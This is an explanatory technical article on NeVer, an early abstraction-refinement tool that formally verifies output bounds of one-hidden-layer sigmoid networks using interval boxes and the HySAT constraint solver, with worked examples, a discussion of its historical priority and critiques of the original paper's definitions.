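# NeVer and abstraction-refinement verification of multilayer perceptrons

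## What was NeVer meant to prove, and about which networks?

NeVer (for "neural networks verifier") is a program that tries to prove that a trained neural network's output stays within given bounds for every input the network may receive. Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, computer scientists at the University of Genoa, introduced it in 2010 and worked with it until 2012. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that mathematically proves properties of hardware and software, with a program doing most of the proving.

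Pulina and Tacchella wrote *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* because nobody had an effective way to rule out hazardous outputs from neural networks. As a result, with some exceptions, engineers used the networks only in systems at the lowest safety integrity levels, the grades safety standards use to rank how dependable a system must be.

### The network

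A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers that a training procedure tunes until the function roughly reproduces a set of examples. Its computing units, called neurons, form layers. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron receives the values of all neurons in the layer before it. The MLPs that NeVer verifies have n inputs, one hidden layer of m neurons and a single output.

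Each hidden neuron j first computes a weighted sum of the inputs x_1, …, x_n:

y_j = Σ_i a_ji x_i + b_j

Training fixes the weights a_ji and the constant b_j, the neuron's bias. The neuron then applies the logistic function, also known as the sigmoid:

σ(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−r))

This S-shaped function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 for large negative r, equals one half at r = 0 and approaches 1 for large positive r. The output neuron adds up the results with weights c_j and a bias d of its own:

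ν(x) = Σ_j c_j σ(y_j) + d

Apart from σ, the network uses only addition and multiplication by constants. Even with one hidden layer, such networks can in principle approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely, provided m is large enough, by the universal approximation theorem.

Pulina and Tacchella's running example is the Unimate PUMA 500, a robot arm with six joints. Their network takes the six joint angles and predicts the position of the end of the arm along one axis. It has three hidden neurons and 25 parameters: 18 input weights, three output weights and four biases. They trained it on 141 examples from a simulator.

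### The property

The user of NeVer supplies an input box I, which is one interval of allowed values for each input, and two safety bounds l and h. The network is safe if

for every x in I: l ≤ ν(x) ≤ h

In the robot example, every training position lies between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, the range Pulina and Tacchella considered safe for motion, so a prediction outside it counts as misbehaviour. They mention other quantities with natural limits, such as the dose of a drug or the share of a component in a mixture.

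A network that always outputs zero satisfies the robot bounds but is useless as a model of the arm, so proving the property does not show that the network works. The proof also does not cover inputs outside the box. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018), a survey that Pulina and Tacchella co-wrote, classifies the property as a global invariance, meaning that a condition on the input implies a condition on the output over the whole input domain. A local invariance is the same kind of property restricted to one region of that domain.

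### Why testing does not settle it

The robot network was good by the usual standards of machine learning. Pulina and Tacchella estimated its error by leaving out one example at a time, training on the other 140 and comparing the prediction with the omitted value. The root mean squared error was 0.024 metres and the median error was 0.020 metres. The largest error in only 141 trials was 0.123 metres, about five times the root mean squared error. An average does not measure how far the worst input in the box will push the output.

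Trying every input is impossible, since the box contains infinitely many. Even a coarse grid of 100 values per joint has 100⁶ points, or a trillion, and leaves the gaps unexamined. Random sampling needs far fewer points, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. If 3,000 random inputs all give outputs within bounds, a standard statistical rule lets us conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most about one input in a thousand violates them. A violating region of that size may still exist, and a robot doing repetitive work could enter it repeatedly, because its movements are not random draws from the box.

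Since σ always lies between 0 and 1, the output must lie between d plus the sum of the negative c_j and d plus the sum of the positive ones. These limits are usually far too wide because they assume that each hidden neuron can take its worst extreme value independently, although all the neurons receive the same six angles and cannot vary independently. A useful proof has to take that dependence into account.

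### What a constraint solver contributes

A satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver is a program that takes constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether any values of the variables satisfy the whole formula. Leofante and colleagues give the example "x ≥ y and (y > 0 or x > 0) and y ≤ 0". The solver first replaces the inequalities with letters, using A for x ≥ y, B for y > 0 and C for x > 0. Because y ≤ 0 is the opposite of y > 0, the formula becomes "A and (B or C) and not B". A Boolean search engine finds that this formula holds when A is true, B is false and C is true. A second component, the theory solver, then checks whether any actual numbers fit that choice. The values x = 1 and y = 0 do, so the constraints are satisfiable.

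If the constraints had been incompatible, the theory solver would have identified the conflicting ones, and the Boolean engine would have excluded that combination and looked for another. This repeats until the solver finds a solution or proves that none exists by ruling out every combination.

To prove a network safe, one therefore has the solver search for an input that violates the bounds. The constraints require x to lie in the input box, the y_j and ν(x) to follow from x by the formulas above, and ν(x) to be below l or above h. If the solver establishes that no solution exists, no input in the box violates the bounds, and the proof covers infinitely many inputs. If it finds a solution, the value of x is a counterexample that an engineer can inspect.

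The obstacle is the exponential inside σ. Linear constraints have reliable decision procedures, but Pulina and Tacchella call the theories that handle functions like the exponential "undecidable", citing the paper on their solver. This means that no algorithm can answer every question in them correctly in finite time. That is true of real arithmetic with the sine function, but the question is open for the exponential alone. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie showed in 1996 that a decision procedure exists for that case if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is true. The difference hardly mattered to someone building a tool in 2010, since no practical exact procedure was available. Pulina and Tacchella add that even with rational approximations of the real numbers, realistic networks could require a prohibitive amount of computation.

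NeVer avoids the exponential function in each sigmoid by replacing the sigmoid with interval boxes that enclose its curve, so the solver has only linear constraints. The boxes allow more behaviour than the real network has, so a proof about them also holds for the network, but a counterexample may be false and has to be checked.

### The tool and its four papers

Pulina and Tacchella wrote NeVer in C++ as a proof of concept, using two existing components. SHARK, a machine-learning library, represents, trains and retrains the networks. HySAT, a solver that combines Boolean search with interval reasoning over real variables, checks the boxed version of the network. The user supplies the training examples, the number of hidden neurons, the number of training rounds and the safety bounds, and NeVer trains the network and then tries to verify it. Any solver that combines Boolean reasoning with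 linear arithmetic could replace HySAT.

The publication list of Neural Verification, the Genoa researchers' project page, has four papers from this period:

- *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV) in 2010, introduced the boxes, the proof that they are sound, the refinement loop and the retraining of networks on false counterexamples.
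- In the *Annals of Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, Pulina and Tacchella (2011), in *NeVer*, described the structure of the tool and its main algorithm, and reported results on several case studies.
- *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers*, at the conference of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AI*IA) in 2011, compared leading solvers on problems of this kind, which proved hard for them.
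- In *AI Communications*, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) extended that comparison. Leofante and colleagues credit this paper with further properties too, among them local invariance and global sensitivity, which concerns how strongly the output reacts to changes in the input.

### Was it the first?

The 2010 paper ends by claiming that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet investigated formal verification of "a functional Machine Learning technique". It discusses some related work, including Diana Gordon's on adaptive agents, but sets Gordon's aside because it concerns systems with discrete states, whereas an MLP has no state and takes continuous inputs. The reference list omits two much more closely related lines of research.

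Leofante and colleagues date the first attempts at rigorous verification of neural networks to the early 2000s, with aircraft as the main motive. They cite Radoslaw Zakrzewski's work of 2001 and *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks*, a 2007 handbook by Laura Pullum and others on how an organisation should plan, test and document such a system. Following the handbook produces evidence about the development process but does not prove a theorem about a particular network.

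Zakrzewski gave a different kind of guarantee. He worked on fuel gauges for an aerospace manufacturer, where a compact network was to replace a large look-up table. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, evaluated the difference between network and table on a uniform grid of test points, then used the maximal growth rates of both functions to bound the difference everywhere between those points. A patent describes the procedure in detail, and its European version, the European Patent Office's *EP 1250648 B1* (2003), has a priority date of 16 December 1999. Zakrzewski's *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software* covers the same kind of network as NeVer, with one hidden layer and one output, and uses the logistic function as an example activation. Before turning to the error against the table, he bounds the network's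 output over a rectangular input domain, which is the problem NeVer addresses.

His method rests on a Lipschitz constant K, a number such that the outputs for two inputs never differ by more than K times the distance between the inputs. It can come straight from the weights. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so in the notation used above

K = ¼ Σ_j |c_j| √(Σ_i a_ji²)

will do. The procedure cuts the input box into small cells and evaluates the network at every corner. Inside a cell, the output can differ from the average over the corners by at most K·D, where D is the largest possible average distance from a point of the cell to its corners. The lowest and highest of these limits over all cells bound the output on the whole box. If the margin K·D is too wide, the user shrinks the cells and repeats.

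This is a full proof, but it can require a lot of computation. For example, if a network has six inputs, each ranging over one radian, and K is one metre per radian, then D is about 1.68 times the side of a cell, and a margin of 0.05 metres requires 34 cells along each axis. The grid then has 35⁶ corners, which means about 1.8 billion evaluations, and a seventh input would multiply that number by more than 35. Extra hidden neurons add far less computation, since they only raise K and the time each evaluation takes.

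*Verification of performance of a neural network estimator* (Zakrzewski, 2002) extended the method to networks that estimate a quantity from sensor readings, and *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) extended the Lipschitz approach to polynomial networks. Zakrzewski's 2004 European patent application, *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, uses confidence intervals to reduce the number of samples, returning to the probabilistic kind of assurance that NeVer was meant to improve on.

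Leofante and colleagues defend the 2010 paper's priority by saying that Zakrzewski's approach was analytical and did not consider "algorithmic verification". This distinction holds only if "algorithmic" means giving the problem to an automated reasoning tool. The patent contains flowcharts for programming the procedure on a computer, and the abstract of the 2002 estimator paper calls the method an algorithm.

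The other omission dates from 1994, when Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, proved statements of the form "if the input lies in this box, the network assigns it to class C". *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) defines a rule as a condition on the input that implies a condition on the output. Such a rule either holds globally or fails for some input. NeVer's safety property fits this definition exactly.

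Thrun attached an interval to each neuron's activation and added the opposite of the rule he wanted to prove as an interval on the output. Linear programming then tightened the intervals one at a time, forwards and backwards through the layers. If they became contradictory, no input in the input box could break the rule. His test case was a robot arm with a table beneath it. A network with five hidden neurons modelled the arm's position, and the classes were "safe" and "unsafe". After 10,000 rules he had covered 84.4 per cent of the input space. The rules he proved were exactly true of the network, but the method could miss true ones because it examined each layer of weights separately.

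So the 2010 claim is too broad as worded. Thrun had proved input-output statements about sigmoid networks 16 years earlier, and Zakrzewski had a computer procedure for guaranteed output bounds. But neither gave the network to a general-purpose solver of Boolean and arithmetic constraints, or used the solver's false counterexamples to decide when to refine the approximation and what to add to the training data. Pulina and Tacchella were the first to combine these.

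## How does a sigmoid network become a set of interval boxes?

Pulina and Tacchella build the boxed version of the network by calculating with intervals instead of single numbers. The idea comes from abstract interpretation, a theory that Cousot and Cousot presented in *Abstract interpretation* (1977) as a unified approach to program analysis methods that had seemed unrelated.

Abstract interpretation replaces one calculation per input with one calculation per set of inputs. In his textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Aws Albarghouthi explains it with the function x + 1. Adding 1 to each end of the interval [0, 10] gives the interval of outputs, [1, 11], so two additions cover infinitely many inputs.

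### From a set of numbers to an interval and back

Pulina and Tacchella start with two mappings. Abstraction, written α, turns a set X of real numbers into the smallest interval that encloses it:

α(X) = [min X, max X]

Concretization, written γ, turns an interval into the set of all numbers in it. For example, α turns the set {0.2, 0.5, 0.9} into the interval [0.2, 0.9], and γ turns that interval into the set of every number from 0.2 to 0.9, including 0.3, which was not in the first set. Applying α and then γ can add numbers but never removes any, so whatever holds for all numbers in the interval also holds for the first set.

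The two mappings have three further properties. Enlarging a set never shrinks its interval, enlarging an interval never shrinks its set, and applying γ and then α to an interval gives back the same interval. Mathematicians call such a pair a Galois connection, and abstract interpretation uses it to link real values with their approximations. Min and max exist only for sets with a smallest and a largest member, and the set of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 has neither. For such sets, the tightest lower and upper bounds are used instead. This does not affect NeVer, because its input boxes include their end points.

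For a set of input vectors, α encloses each component separately, so the result is a box. The two points (0, 0) and (1, 1) become the square [0, 1] × [0, 1], which also contains (0, 1). Albarghouthi calls intervals "non-relational" because they record the range of each variable but not, in this example, that the two variables always had the same value.

An abstract network ν̃ takes one interval per input and returns one interval as its output. It is consistent (most later authors say "sound") if, for every set X of inputs from the input box I,

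{ν(x) | x in X} ⊆ γ(ν̃(α(X)))

Given the box around a set of inputs X, a consistent abstract network returns an interval that contains every output of the concrete network for members of X. The interval may be wider than necessary.

Ordinary interval arithmetic satisfies this condition for the linear parts of the network, so only the sigmoid needs a new construction. Adding two intervals means adding their lower ends and their upper ends, so [1, 3] + [10, 20] = [11, 23]. Multiplying an interval by a constant multiplies both ends, and a negative constant also swaps them, so −2 · [1, 3] = [−6, −2].

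### How much the sigmoid can rise over a step

Like Zakrzewski's Lipschitz constant, the boxes depend on the sigmoid's slope never exceeding 1/4. This bound holds because the slope at r is σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), a product of two numbers that add up to 1. The product is largest when both numbers are 1/2, which happens at r = 0.

Over a distance p, a function can rise by at most p times its largest slope. The sigmoid also never falls. Together these facts give the inequality on which the whole abstraction rests:

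0 ≤ σ(x + p) − σ(x) ≤ p/4, for every x and every positive p

With p = 0.5, the sigmoid can rise by at most 0.125 over any step. This bound is almost exact between 0 and 0.5, where the sigmoid rises by 0.122, but it is about twice the actual rise of 0.063 between 1.5 and 2, where the curve has begun to flatten.

### The boxes

NeVer cuts the horizontal axis of the sigmoid into steps of width p, starting at zero. For an input r, let g(r) be the start of the step that contains it:

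g(r) = p · ⌊r/p⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. Since r is never below g(r) and lies less than p above it, the inequality gives

σ(g(r)) ≤ σ(r) ≤ σ(g(r)) + p/4

These two limits form a box around the curve on that step. For p = 0.5, every input from 0.5 up to but not including 1.0 has g(r) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) = 0.622, the box covers outputs in [0.622, 0.747]. The solver may pick any value in this interval for any input in the step.

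Covering every input with steps of equal width would take infinitely many boxes, so Pulina and Tacchella use a single box at each end. They define x₀ as the point where σ(x₀) = p/4 and x₁ as the point where σ(x₁) = 1 − p/4. The box is [0, p/4] for every input up to x₀ and [1 − p/4, 1] for every input from x₁ upwards. In these regions the sigmoid is saturated, meaning it is close to 0 or 1 and hardly changes. Solving the equations gives x₁ = ln(4/p − 1) and x₀ = −x₁, or ±1.946 for p = 0.5. The 2010 definition allows any positive p, but x₀ is less than x₁ only when p is below 2.

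At p = 0.5, the starting value in the robot experiment, this makes ten boxes:

| Input r of the neuron | Box | Real range of σ(r) |
|---|---|---|
| up to −1.946 | [0, 0.125] | 0 to 0.125 |
| −1.946 to −1.5 | [0.119, 0.244] | 0.125 to 0.182 |
| −1.5 to −1.0 | [0.182, 0.307] | 0.182 to 0.269 |
| −1.0 to −0.5 | [0.269, 0.394] | 0.269 to 0.378 |
| −0.5 to 0 | [0.378, 0.503] | 0.378 to 0.500 |
| 0 to 0.5 | [0.500, 0.625] | 0.500 to 0.622 |
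| 0.5 to 1.0 | [0.622, 0.747] | 0.622 to 0.731 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | [0.731, 0.856] | 0.731 to 0.818 |
| 1.5 to 1.946 | [0.818, 0.943] | 0.818 to 0.875 |
| from 1.946 | [0.875, 1] | 0.875 to 1 |

If the input is an interval [x_a, x_b], the abstract sigmoid σ̃_p returns the interval from the lower limit of the box for x_a to the upper limit of the box for x_b. For example, it maps [0.7, 1.2] to [0.622, 0.856].

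The boxes could have been tighter without increasing their number. Albarghouthi uses the values of σ at the two ends of each step as the limits, which reproduces the right-hand column of the table. This relies only on the sigmoid always increasing, not on a bound for its slope, so it works for any function that always increases or always decreases. He credits this encoding to a 2017 paper by Rüdiger Ehlers, and the first encoding of neural networks as constraints for verification to Pulina and Tacchella. The p/4 rule also extends to tanh, another common S-shaped function, but the boxes would have height p because the largest slope of tanh is 1.

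### Two slips in the printed definition

The definition in the 2010 paper differs from the one above in two places. First, the paper has σ(⌊x/p⌋) where σ(p · ⌊x/p⌋) is needed for consistency, so it uses the step's number instead of its position. With p = 0.5 and x = 0.7, the step number is 1, and the printed formula gives the box [0.731, 0.856]. The real value, σ(0.7) = 0.668, is outside this box, as is σ(x) for every other x in that step. The printed formula is correct only when p = 1. This is most likely a typographical error, since Pulina and Tacchella state in the same passage that the abstraction is consistent by construction.

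Second, they list five cases for an interval [x_a, x_b], depending on which ends lie in a saturated region, but there are six. They omit the interval that starts at or below x₀ and ends at or above x₁, whose box has to be [0, 1]. With p = 0.5, this case covers any interval from −1.946 or lower to 1.946 or higher. A hidden neuron can easily have such a range over a whole input box, because it adds up several inputs that each vary.

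### Why a safe abstract network means a safe concrete one

Replacing σ in the network's formula with σ̃_p, and the sums and products with their interval versions, gives the abstract network:

ν̃_p([x]) = Σ_j c_j σ̃_p(ỹ_j([x])) + d, where ỹ_j([x]) = Σ_i a_ji [x_i] + b_j

Here [x] stands for one interval per input. To see why a proof about ν̃_p carries over to ν, take any single input x from the input box:

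1. Treat x as a box of zero width. Interval arithmetic on intervals of zero width is ordinary arithmetic, so each ỹ_j is exactly the weighted sum y_j that the concrete neuron receives.
2. The box for y_j encloses the curve at that point, so σ(y_j) lies in σ̃_p(y_j).
3. Multiplying by c_j, adding up and adding d keeps every real value inside its interval. Hence ν(x) lies in the interval ν̃_p(x).
4. If ν̃_p(x) lies within the safety bounds [l, h], then ν(x) does too.

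If the solver proves that ν̃_p(x) stays within the bounds for every x in the input box, the concrete network is safe. The converse does not hold, because the solver may return a spurious counterexample, an input that does not violate the bounds in the concrete network. Albarghouthi therefore calls such an encoding sound but incomplete.

Pulina and Tacchella state the condition to be proved more strongly than the argument requires. They ask for ν̃_p([x]) to lie within [l, h] for every box [x] inside the input box, including the input box itself. Since enlarging a box never narrows its output interval, checking this condition would only require evaluating the abstract network once, on the whole input box. This check would need no solver and would rarely succeed.

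A made-up network with two hidden neurons shows the difference. Both neurons receive the same input x, and the network outputs σ(x) − σ(x), which is always zero. If x ranges over [−2, 2] and p = 0.5, the abstract sigmoid of the whole range is [0, 1] for both neurons, so the output interval is [−1, 1]. For any single x, both neurons use the same box of height 0.125, so the output interval is only [−0.125, 0.125]. A solver that treats the inputs as real variables can examine individual inputs this way, which keeps the link between the two neurons. The crude output limits lose this link because they put every sigmoid at its worst extreme.

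Thrun attached intervals to neurons in 1994, and the 2010 paper also used interval arithmetic. Albarghouthi overlooks both in writing that the technique first appeared in neural-network verification in several papers from 2018. The 2018 papers did make it common to pass the whole input box through the network.

The consistency proof assumes real numbers, but a computer runs the network with rounded ones. Caterina Urban and Antoine Miné, in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), raise this concern about the whole group of verifiers in which they place NeVer. Albarghouthi cites work showing that a network proved robust in real arithmetic may not be robust at the level of bits. For a robot arm with bounds in tenths of a metre, the rounding error is probably far too small to matter, but the proof does not cover it.

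### How far the abstract output can stray

For a single input, every box has a height of exactly p/4, including the two at the saturated ends. Multiplying a box by the output weight c_j multiplies its height by |c_j|, and adding intervals adds their widths. The output interval of the abstract network therefore has the width

(p/4) · Σ_j |c_j|

This width is the slack of the abstraction. For example, suppose a network has output weights 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4 and a bias d of zero. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1.8, so at p = 0.5 the slack is 1.8 × 0.125 = 0.225. If each sigmoid could take any value between 0 and 1, the slack would be 1.8.

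Suppose an input gives the three hidden neurons the weighted sums 0.7, −0.3 and 1.2. The calculation is then:

| Neuron | Box for σ | Output weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.6225, 0.7475] | 0.8 | [0.4980, 0.5980] |
| 2 | [0.3775, 0.5025] | −0.6 | [−0.3015, −0.2265] |
| 3 | [0.7311, 0.8561] | 0.4 | [0.2924, 0.3424] |
| Sum | | | [0.4889, 0.7139] |

The concrete network outputs 0.587 for this input, but the abstract output reaches 0.714. If the upper safety bound h were 0.7, the solver could therefore return this input as a spurious counterexample.

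The slack also limits where spurious counterexamples can occur. The abstract output interval always contains the real output, so it can cross a bound only if the real output is less than one slack away from that bound, or already beyond it. If the concrete network always stays at least a margin δ inside both bounds, the abstract network is safe as soon as

p ≤ 4δ / Σ_j |c_j|

For the weights above and a margin of 0.05, this means p ≤ 0.111. A small p makes the search longer, since each neuron needs 178 boxes at p = 0.05 instead of ten.

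*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result, which bounds the output error of a network with any number of layers by a weighted sum of the errors at its individual neurons. The paper uses this bound to give some neurons more pieces than others. NeVer uses a single p for the whole network, so both neurons in the example have equally fine boxes, but the one with weight 0.8 causes twice as much slack as the one with weight 0.4.

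### Flat boxes, not sloped pieces

Later authors often describe this abstraction as more refined than it was. Guy Katz and colleagues write in *Reluplex* (2017) that Pulina and Tacchella replace the sigmoids with "piecewise linear approximations", and Urban and Miné use the same words. Schwartz and colleagues call it a form of piecewise affine abstraction, where "affine" means a straight line that need not pass through the origin, but they then correctly describe the boxes as a series of intervals with one width parameter.

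The label "piecewise linear" is correct, since a flat line is straight, but it suggests pieces that follow the curve. NeVer's bounds on σ are constant on each step, so they give the solver no information about how σ changes within it.

Sloped pieces would have been much more accurate than boxes. Between 0.5 and 1.0, the straight line joining the curve's endpoints stays within about 0.003 of σ, so a sloped strip of that thickness would enclose the curve. The box is 0.125 high, about forty times as thick. Halving p halves the height of a box but cuts the thickness of a strip to about a quarter. Sloped strips are also linear constraints, so NeVer's type of solver could have handled them. Schwartz and colleagues consider up to five sloped pieces enough to approximate a sigmoid well.

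Urban and Miné also describe p as the number of intervals, but p is their width. NeVer refines the abstraction by dividing p by the refinement rate r, which is greater than 1. If p were the number of intervals, each refinement would leave fewer of them and make the abstraction coarser.

### A smaller p does not always give a smaller box

Pulina and Tacchella claim that if p < q, then σ̃_p([x]) lies inside σ̃_q([x]) for every interval [x], which would mean that refining the abstraction only removes possible outputs. They give no proof, and a direct calculation with their experimental settings, a starting p of 0.5 and a refinement rate of 1.1, contradicts the claim at the first refinement.

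The first refinement reduces p from 0.5 to 0.5/1.1 = 0.4545. At p = 0.5, the input x = 0.48 falls in the step that starts at 0, whose box is [0.500, 0.625]. At p = 0.4545, x falls in the step that starts at 0.4545, whose box is [0.612, 0.725]. Both boxes contain the real value, σ(0.48) = 0.618. The new box is shorter, but its upper limit is 0.1 higher because the refinement also moved the start of the step that contains x.

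As a result, a property provable with coarse boxes may not be provable with slightly finer ones. Take a network that consists of one sigmoid, with inputs from 0.46 to 0.49 and safety bounds of 0.5 and 0.65 on the output. The real outputs lie between 0.613 and 0.620, so the network is safe, and the abstract network proves it at p = 0.5. At p = 0.4545 the abstract output reaches 0.725 and the proof fails. With further divisions by 1.1, the proof keeps failing until the sixth refinement, when p is 0.282 and the upper limit is 0.641. Proofs by NeVer are still valid, since the abstraction is consistent at every p separately.

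Dividing p by a whole number k would remove most of the problem. Each old step would then split into k equal parts. The sigmoid rises by at most p/(4k) over each part, so even the last part's box cannot extend above the old box.

This does not hold near the saturated ends, where x₀ and x₁ move outwards as p shrinks. At p = 0.5 the input −1.95 lies in the saturated region and has the box [0, 0.125]. At p = 0.25 it lies in an ordinary step and has the box [0.119, 0.182], which extends above the first box.

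If the refinement step kept only the overlap of the new box and the old one, every refinement would be an improvement, whatever the refinement rate. Both boxes contain σ(x), so their overlap does too, and the abstraction stays consistent. For x = 0.48 the overlap is [0.612, 0.625], much narrower than either box. The solver would have to handle more pieces, because the overlap could change at the boundaries of both grids.

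## How does HySAT search the boxed network?

NeVer passes the boxed network to HySAT, which searches for an input that pushes the output outside the safety bounds. HySAT's core is the iSAT algorithm, which Fränzle, Herde and colleagues (2007) presented in *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure*. An older solver, also called HySAT, handled only linear constraints. On the tool's web page, the University of Oldenburg's *HySAT*, the developers ask readers not to confuse the two. Pulina and Tacchella cite the 2007 paper, so they used the newer solver.

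Most SMT solvers separate the Boolean engine from the theory solver that checks the arithmetic. Fränzle (2007), in *Automatic Verification of Hybrid Systems*, argues that this works badly for functions like the exponential because the theory solver may return "don't know" and has trouble finding the small set of conflicting constraints that the Boolean engine needs to continue. iSAT therefore runs one search over both Boolean and real variables. A Boolean variable starts with two possible values, a real variable starts with an interval, and the search narrows both in the same way.

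### Narrowing, splitting and learning

HySAT first breaks every constraint into primitive constraints with one operation each, adding helper variables where needed. Fränzle's example, x² + y ≤ 6, becomes

h₁ = x², h₂ = h₁ + y, h₂ ≤ 6

Suppose x and y both lie in [−10, 10]. Interval arithmetic then gives [0, 100] for h₁ and [−10, 110] for h₂, and the constraint h₂ ≤ 6 cuts the second interval to [−10, 6]. The solver then works backwards from h₂. Since h₁ = h₂ − y, h₁ can be at most 6 + 10 = 16, so x must lie in [−4, 4], and y = h₂ − h₁ can be at most 6. This procedure, interval constraint propagation, has removed about two thirds of the starting box without losing a solution.

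The remaining box still contains points that violate the constraint, such as x = 4 and y = 6, but propagation cannot shrink it further. HySAT then splits one of the intervals and propagates again in each part. If a part has x in [3, 4] and y in [0, 3], h₂ is at least 9, so the part contains no solution and HySAT discards it. If both variables lie in [−2, 2], h₂ is at most 6 and every point in the part is a solution.

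Many parts would fail for the same reason, so HySAT learns from each failure. It traces which bounds caused the contradiction and adds a clause, a list of conditions joined by "or", that rules out that combination of bounds for the rest of the search. In another of Fränzle's examples, the constraints include x > y and z = x·y. If the search reaches y > 2 and z < 2, x must also exceed 2, so x·y exceeds 4, which contradicts z < 2. HySAT then adds the clause "x ≤ 2 or y ≤ 2 or z ≥ 2". Fränzle credits this kind of learning, along with a few other techniques, with a thousandfold increase in the size of the purely Boolean formulas that solvers can handle.

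### One hidden neuron as constraints

Pulina and Tacchella describe their formula only as a Boolean combination of linear arithmetic constraints. Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, wrote out such a formula for similar boxes, with one implication per box. Applied to the first hidden neuron of the robot network at p = 0.5, their pattern gives:

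y₁ = a₁₁x₁ + … + a₁₆x₆ + b₁
(y₁ ≤ −1.946) → (0 ≤ s₁ ≤ 0.125)
(−1.946 < y₁ < −1.5) → (0.119 ≤ s₁ ≤ 0.244)
…
(0.5 ≤ y₁ < 1.0) → (0.622 ≤ s₁ ≤ 0.747)
…
(y₁ ≥ 1.946) → (0.875 ≤ s₁ ≤ 1)

The variable s₁ stands for the neuron's output. There are ten implications, one for each box. The other two neurons need the same constraints with their own weights. The output and the negated safety bounds complete the formula:

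v = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + c₃s₃ + d
(v < −0.35) or (v > 0.35)

The encoding of the whole robot network has four equations, 30 implications and one "or", plus an interval for each of the six joint angles. Since "A → B" means "not A, or B", each implication translates directly into clauses.

The box limits are values of σ with infinitely many decimals, so whoever writes the formula has to round lower limits down and upper limits up. Otherwise, a box could miss a small part of the curve.

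### Two neurons by hand

The made-up network from the previous section has two hidden neurons that both receive x, and its output σ(x) − σ(x) is always zero. Let x range over [−2, 2], with p = 0.5 and safety bounds of −0.45 and 0.45. The formula consists of y₁ = x, y₂ = x, ten implications per neuron, v = s₁ − s₂ and the condition "v < −0.45 or v > 0.45". A single evaluation on the whole input box cannot prove these bounds, but HySAT can, as follows:

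1. It tries v > 0.45. Since s₂ is at least 0, s₁ must be above 0.45. Since s₁ is at most 1, s₂ must be below 0.55.
2. It uses the implications backwards. All four boxes for inputs below −0.5 end at 0.394 or lower, so s₁ > 0.45 leaves only y₁ ≥ −0.5. All four boxes for inputs from 0.5 upwards start at 0.622 or higher, so s₂ < 0.55 leaves only y₂ < 0.5. Both y₁ and y₂ equal x, so x lies between −0.5 and 0.5.
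3. Two boxes remain possible for each neuron. The solver cannot yet tell which implication applies, so propagation stops and HySAT splits the interval for x, say at 0.
4. If x is at least 0, both neurons have the box [0.500, 0.625], so v is at most 0.125. This contradicts v > 0.45, and HySAT learns the clause "v ≤ 0.45 or x < 0".
5. The clause forces x below 0, where both neurons have the box [0.378, 0.503]. Again v is at most 0.125, so v > 0.45 is impossible.
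6. Only v < −0.45 is left. The same steps with the two neurons swapped rule it out too, and HySAT returns "unsatisfiable".

In step 2, one neuron sets a lower bound on x and the other sets an upper bound. A single forward evaluation cannot combine the two bounds because it never calculates from the output back to the input.

### What the two answers guarantee

An answer of "unsatisfiable" proves that the formula has no solution, because propagation removes only values that belong to no solution, the parts of a split together cover the whole interval, and every learned clause follows from the formula. The solver stores its bounds as floating-point numbers but rounds them outwards, so its own rounding errors cannot remove a solution (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015, *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*). The proof still depends on the solver having no bugs.

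A returned box is much weaker evidence. For example, the constraints y = x and y = x + 0.000001, with both variables in [0, 1], contradict each other, but each round of propagation moves the bounds by only a millionth, so reaching the contradiction would take about half a million rounds. To avoid this, iSAT discards a new bound that improves too little on the old one. It also stops splitting intervals already narrower than a set minimum. If a box survives, the solver returns it as a "candidate solution". Scheibler and colleagues explain that every primitive constraint has a solution somewhere in such a box, but there may be no single point that satisfies all of them.

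A solver can sometimes certify more than this. The University of Freiburg's *isat3 manual* (2016), for a later version of the solver, shows a sample run with the result "satisfiable with all values in the given intervals". NeVer still has to test every returned box on the concrete network, because even a genuine solution of the boxed formula may be spurious.

### Points or intervals?

The 2010 paper states a condition on every box inside the input box. Read literally, this condition needs only one interval evaluation to check, but Pulina and Tacchella use HySAT to search for an interval vector [x] that violates it.

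Refinement would not fix the literal version. In the two-neuron example, as p approaches zero, the abstract sigmoid of [−2, 2] shrinks only to [0.119, 0.881], and the output interval to [−0.762, 0.762]. With safety bounds of ±0.45, the condition would therefore fail at every p. NeVer would test the midpoint x = 0 on the concrete network, find no violation, divide p by the refinement rate and repeat indefinitely.

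HySAT's proof worked because x was a single real variable, so both neurons received the same value. Pulina and Tacchella most likely encoded the robot's joint angles in the same way, with one real variable each, so that HySAT searched for a single input. The intervals in their description would then be the small boxes that HySAT returns. Their results support this inference. For three of the safety bounds they tried, NeVer found a real violation only after 8, 9 and 12 rounds of the loop. If HySAT had returned the whole input box each time, NeVer would have tested the same midpoint on the same network in every round, so it would have found the violation in the first round or never.

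When the search is over points, the slack of the abstraction vanishes as p shrinks, so refinement works as intended. The solver adds a little slack of its own, because a candidate box has some width. If each input varies by w within the box, the weighted sum of neuron j varies by w · Σ_i |a_ji|, and the output by at most

(w/4) · Σ_j |c_j| Σ_i |a_ji|

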